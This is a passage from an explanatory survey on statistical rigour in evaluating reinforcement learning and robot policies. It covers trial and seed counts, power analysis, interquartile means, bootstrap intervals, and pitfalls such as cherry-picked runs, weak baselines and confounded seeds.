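Comparing two policies takes even more trials if the difference is small. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a study needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. It needs fewer if the difference is larger or the policies share starting conditions. The survey of robot hands proposes 57 matched pairs of trials for a 20-point difference. This assumes that the two policies get different outcomes in 30% of the pairs, a rate that the literature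 doesn't report. The survey's full protocol for comparing two policies on three tasks, including tests on new objects, needs 942 trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports nearly 2,700 trials on real robots. For each combination of policy, task and condition, the team ran 50 trials on real robots and 200 in simulation.

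Stopping a test early can save trials, but in an ordinary test the researcher has to fix the number in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes false discoveries more likely. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a test that stays valid when the researcher checks after every trial, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests that allow this. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to graded scores, which give credit for completing part of a task. This took up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. In one comparison that the survey cites, graded scores reduced the number of trials from 80 to 18. These are the best cases, and Snyder, Hancock and colleagues' test has its biggest advantage over the earlier tests when the two policies are hard to tell apart and the comparison needs the most trials.

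Choosing trials for convenience can bias a score. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation with 50 episodes on each of 54 task variants. Random samples of six episodes per variant gave scores averaging 34.6, with 95% of the scores between 30.7 and 38.5. Taking the first six recorded episodes gave 36.6, which is well within that range but two points above the random-sample average. The range reflects only the variation from sampling episodes within these 54 variants, and other tasks would add more.

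All these trial counts assume that the trials are independent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues formally assume that each trial's starting state is a new draw from the same distribution. Real experiments often break this assumption. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, a robot does one job after another without a reset, so a mess left by one job can interfere with the next. Its developers recommend using whole runs as the unit of analysis or correcting for the dependence between jobs.

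Repeated trials with the same object are dependent too. According to the survey of robot hands, a claim about unseen objects needs 93 different objects to be accurate to within 10 points, because the number of objects matters far more than the number of trials with each. Of the 40 papers that state how many unseen objects they tested, half used ten or fewer.

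## Averaging over a few training runs

Training the same code again produces a different agent. In the variance formula from the previous section, the error from this source shrinks only with more training runs, not with more test goals. Training runs take a lot of compute, so most papers average between three and ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

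### Why identical code produces different agents

Two runs initially differ only by chance, for example in their starting weights. In supervised learning, the two networks would still train on the same data. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines what data the agent collects, so a small early difference can grow. Suppose two agents train in the 8 by 8 grid, where only the goal gives a reward. One reaches the goal by chance in its third episode, becomes slightly more likely to go there again, and so gets more successes to learn from. The other doesn't reach the goal in its first 100 episodes, and by then it may have developed a habit, such as pushing against a wall, that makes reaching the goal even less likely.

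Fixing the run seed doesn't always remove the variation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that GPU calculations can give slightly different results even with the same seed.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much runs differ by training agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. Each run's score was its average return over all of training. In about two thirds of the cases, the 100 scores differed significantly from a normal distribution. Some distributions had a long tail, and others had two peaks. About 30% of PPO's runs on a pendulum swing-up task failed, with scores near 0. In the paper's supervised-learning experiments, by contrast, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the possible range of scores.

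An average can describe such results poorly. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm and keeps the versions that train the best agents. On a Meta-World task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it at a goal, three runs of one rewritten algorithm earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their average, 964.7, is far from all three.

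### Comparing a program with itself

Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, using the same algorithm and settings but different run seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages as if they came from two algorithms. The learning curves looked clearly different, and a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, gave p = 0.0016. This is the probability of a difference at least that large when both groups come from the same distribution, as they did here.

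The reported p-value is probably too low. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a test that ranks the observed split against all the others can't give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The reported figure is lower, but it comes from t-tests averaged over the whole of training, and t-tests assume roughly normal scores.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found a similar false difference between two groups of five HalfCheetah runs. The test gave p = 0.031, but both groups used the same implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. They then measured how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave a false positive slightly more than the intended 5% of the time. A test based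 on bootstrap intervals, explained in the part after next, did so about 10% of the time.

So a suitable statistical test on five runs per algorithm has a false positive rate not much above its nominal significance level. Comparing two learning curves by eye doesn't limit the false positive rate in this way. The more serious problem with using five runs is that real differences go undetected.

### How many runs a comparison needs

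A power analysis estimates how many runs an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, ε, and two error rates. One is the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, usually 5%, and the other is the chance of missing a real one, often 20%. A pilot study supplies the standard deviations between runs, s₁ and s₂. If the scores are roughly normal, the number of runs per algorithm is approximately

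$$N \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false difference and z_β is 0.842 for a 20% chance of a missed one.

Colas and colleagues worked through an example with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to its actions, and the other by adding noise to the network's weights. With five runs each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. Putting these into the formula gives

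$$N \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (1341^2 + 990^2)}{1382^2} = \frac{6.19 \times 2{,}778{,}381}{1{,}909{,}924} \approx 9$$

A more exact calculation, which accounts for the uncertainty in standard deviations estimated from a small sample, gives ten runs of each. With the original five, the test had a 51% chance of missing the difference. Colas and colleagues then did ten runs of each, and the difference was statistically significant.

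The table extends their calculation to other numbers of runs and to a difference half as large.

| Runs per algorithm | Chance of missing a difference of 1,382 | Chance of missing a difference of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 51% | 81% |
| 10 | 19% | 66% |
| 20 | 3% | 44% |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs, 37 instead of 10, because ε is squared in the formula. Even the larger difference is a 39% improvement over the weaker algorithm, and many papers report much smaller improvements. These run counts assume a one-sided test, which is fair only if the researcher decided in advance which algorithm should win. With a two-sided test, detecting the larger difference takes 13 runs.

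The same calculation works for returns on held-out levels. If each method's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, as in the previous section's invented example, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 50 runs of each method.

Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they do find. In the HalfCheetah example, five runs per algorithm give a significant result only if the measured difference is above about 1,400. If the true difference is 691 and researchers publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least twice the true difference.

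A power analysis uses a standard deviation estimated from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the experiment needs 17 runs, but a pilot of five runs could easily lead a researcher to choose seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the experiment than the analysis prescribes. For many projects, the pilot alone would then take more compute than the whole experiment usually does.

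### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues looked for a way to learn more from a handful of runs. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent plays 26 Atari games for only two to three hours each. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, average the scores over that game's runs, and usually report the median of the 26 averages.

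To test how reliable these medians were, the team trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game and repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results. The medians varied so much between draws that a reliable comparison would take 50 to 100 runs per game, whereas most papers had used three or five. The median was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average advantage over a competitor.

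They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 12.1, the ordinary mean is 1.88, mostly because of the one game with a score of 12.1. The interquartile mean is 0.45, the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

The interquartile mean is steadier than the median because it uses more of the data. With 26 games, the median is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th game averages, so with five runs its value comes directly from ten scores. The interquartile mean averages about 66 of the 130 scores.

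Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to show the remaining uncertainty. For each game, a program randomly draws as many scores as there were runs, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of all the resampled scores and repeats the process thousands of times. The confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these means.

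Pooling the games makes bootstrapping workable with few runs. Three runs of a single game allow only ten different resamples, but three runs of each of 26 games allow 10²⁶ combinations. Colas and colleagues advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, but their advice concerns single tasks, so the two recommendations are compatible. Even with 26 games, though, three runs give intervals that are too narrow. Every resample contains the same 26 games, so the interval covers only the variation between runs and doesn't show how the algorithm would do on other games.

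The reanalysis changed some of the rankings. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. DER also turned out to be better than CURL, whose published score had looked higher because its developers used a protocol based on the maximum score instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with CURL's protocol, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

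### Runs that either succeed or fail

The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the scores, which may be the ones a user most needs to know about. If an algorithm fails completely in one run out of five, trimming can remove every failure.

Li and colleagues' results on Mountain Car, the task of driving a car up a hill, show how this works. The agent loses one point per step, and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means that the car never reached the top. An early test of one rewritten algorithm, with three training runs, gave an average of −178.6. A later test with ten runs gave −144.9. These are the ten returns, from best to worst:

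−120.6, −120.7, −124.4, −124.8, −128.8, −134.7, −141.2, −153.9, −200.0, −200.0

Eight runs solved the task, with an average of about −131, and two failed. No run came close to the overall average of the early test, which happened to include two failures. If the true failure rate is 20%, an average over three runs will take one of four values:

| Failures in three runs | Probability | Approximate average return |
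|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

About half of all three-run experiments would include no failures, so the algorithm would look completely reliable. The interquartile mean of the ten returns also hides the failures, because it discards the two best and two worst runs and averages the remaining six, which gives −134.6.

But leaving out the trimming wouldn't make a small experiment much better at finding failures. An algorithm that fails in 10% of its runs will show no failures in 59% of five-run experiments, whatever average the researcher uses. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing a performance profile alongside the interquartile mean. The profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. On Mountain Car, it would show that 20% of the runs never got above −200.

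The trimmed mean is a reasonable way to compare which algorithm usually does better, but a poor way to judge whether a single training run can be relied on. When runs either succeed or fail, it is clearest to report the number of successes and the average return among them, which here are eight out of ten and −131. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since its exact 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. They are enough to show an improvement, because the original algorithm failed in all ten of its runs. If both algorithms had the same success rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

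Li and colleagues were right to add runs on Mountain Car, but they added them only after a disappointing result and used three runs for the other 25 combinations of task and algorithm. Adding runs only where the first ones look bad biases the overall results upwards. Several other tasks had the same all-or-nothing pattern, including the pick-and-place task, where the average return was 141 times that of the original algorithm because one run in three succeeded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result is better read as a solution that sometimes trains than as a stable improvement.

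To show the full spread of runs, Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores, and highlighting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which aim to contain a chosen share of all possible runs, such as 90%, and get wider when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider these harder to interpret than a percentile range.

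The two approaches should give similar results with 100 runs, but the extra width matters with ten. The range from the worst of ten runs to the best has only a 26% chance of containing at least 90% of the possible outcomes, and raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs. So a percentile range from ten runs can make an algorithm look much more consistent than it is.

### How reported averages mislead

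Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for researchers to train several agents and average only the best few. If the scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. For the first DDPG version in Colas and colleagues' example, selecting runs this way would add about 990 points to the average score, or 72% of the difference between the two algorithms.

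Choosing the best of many algorithms has the same effect as choosing the best checkpoint on the test set. Li and colleagues selected the best of several candidates, then trained it again for the final result. On seven of the nine PPO and DQN tasks, the new score was slightly lower than the score that got the algorithm selected. But they used the same three run seeds both times, so some of the luck that helped it get selected could remain in the final score.

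Error bands are hard to interpret when a paper doesn't define them. Suppose five runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 points. A band of one standard deviation is ±1,000, a band of one standard error is ±447, and a 95% confidence interval is ±1,242. The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while the other two describe the uncertainty of the average and shrink as the number of runs grows. A reader who mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation will think the algorithm is more than twice as consistent as it is.

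Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can mislead. In the pendulum task, the band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't reach the failed runs near 0. Plotting every run as a dot avoids both this problem and mislabelling, and takes hardly any space.

A new method can also win because its competitors had worse settings. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with different policy networks. Its average return was 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Three implementations of TRPO, a close relative of PPO, had returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same network. A researcher could make almost any new method look good by picking the weakest of these as the baseline, perhaps without realising it.

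Li and colleagues checked for this by starting their search from two different baselines on nine tasks. Starting from their own implementation of SAC, the average gain was 35.0%. Starting from established open-source versions, it was 9.2%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between runs. On a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, the search raised the return of their own version by 114%, from 302 to 647, but the open-source version had a return of 713 before any search.

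Comparing algorithms on many tasks can produce false differences by chance. If a researcher compares two equally good algorithms on all 16 Procgen games, with a 5% chance of a false difference on each, the probability of at least one false difference is 56%. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each game is tested at about 0.3%. In the HalfCheetah example, this would raise the number of runs needed from ten to about 21. Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting the size of the improvement with a confidence interval to running significance tests. A single interval for the whole benchmark avoids the problem of multiple tests, but the problem returns if a researcher then picks out the games with the largest gains.

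Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves training time, but the two experiments may not be comparable. Meta-World, the benchmark of robot-arm tasks, originally gave rewards of up to about 1,200 per step. Its developers later replaced them with rewards between 0 and 10 without clearly documenting the change, and papers kept comparing scores from the two versions. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods with each version, using ten runs. The table shows success rates, in percent, on the ten tasks of MT10. The published scores all come from the 2024 paper by Hendawy and colleagues that proposed the method MOORE.

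| Method | Published | Retrained, old rewards | Retrained, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, soft modularisation is last by almost 14 points. When every method uses the new rewards, it is slightly ahead of MOORE and well ahead of PaCo. Its published score almost exactly matches its result with the old rewards, while MOORE's came from the new ones, so the published comparison was largely between two reward functions.

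The rewards don't explain the whole gap, since PaCo's published 85.4 is 12 points above even the better of its two new scores. McLean and colleagues wrote their own implementations, which could differ from the original in some important detail, and the published score may have come from lucky runs. A researcher who retrains the baselines alongside the new method, in the same code and on the same levels, at least knows that the scores measure the same thing.

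### When one seed sets both the network and the levels

A bad run is hard to explain when one integer seeds both the agent and the environment, or when it also decides which levels go into training and testing.

Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, a study of planning that didn't use reinforcement learning. They trained a network to predict how an action changes a situation described in text, and tested it on unseen planning problems. Each of the three seeds (42, 123 and 456) determined both the training and the choice of held-out problems. By coincidence, seeds 42 and 456 gave the same held-out problems in the three types of puzzle they examined. Their scores differed by 1.5 points, which must come from the training itself. The scores from seed 123, which had different held-out problems, differed from theirs by 11.0 points.

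These figures are rough because they come from only three seeds, but they suggest that the choice of problems mattered far more than the randomness of training. They also mean that the reported spread, presented as covering three independent repetitions, covered only two different splits. Repeated splits are likely when there are few problems. If a puzzle type has five problems and the program holds out one at random, at least two of three seeds will share a split 52% of the time.

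Training every combination of network seed and level split, called a crossed design, separates their effects. The scores below are invented success rates, in percent, for three network seeds and three splits.

| | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network seed 0 | 72 | 60 | 81 |
| Network seed 1 | 74 | 61 | 80 |
| Network seed 2 | 70 | 59 | 82 |

A program that ties the network seed to the split would produce only the diagonal of the table, with scores of 72, 61 and 82, and the second run would look like a training failure. In the full table, every network does badly on split B. The averages for the three network seeds are within two points of each other, while the averages for the splits range from 60 to 81.

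The drawback of the crossed design is that nine runs cover only three splits. If the standard deviation is 10 points across splits and 1.5 across networks, the crossed design estimates the overall average with a standard error of 5.8 points. Nine runs that each use a new network seed and a new split have a standard error of 3.4. Changing both at once is therefore better for a researcher who only wants the average and a valid error bar, provided that the splits really differ. A compromise is to train two networks on each of five splits. The difference within each pair shows the effect of training, and the differences between the five pairs' averages mostly show the effect of the levels.

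Two methods being compared should share the same splits, just as they should share test goals. Procgen goes further by using the same 200 training levels for every run, but the spread between runs then leaves out the effect of which levels were chosen. The CoinRun experiments included that effect by drawing new levels for each repetition.
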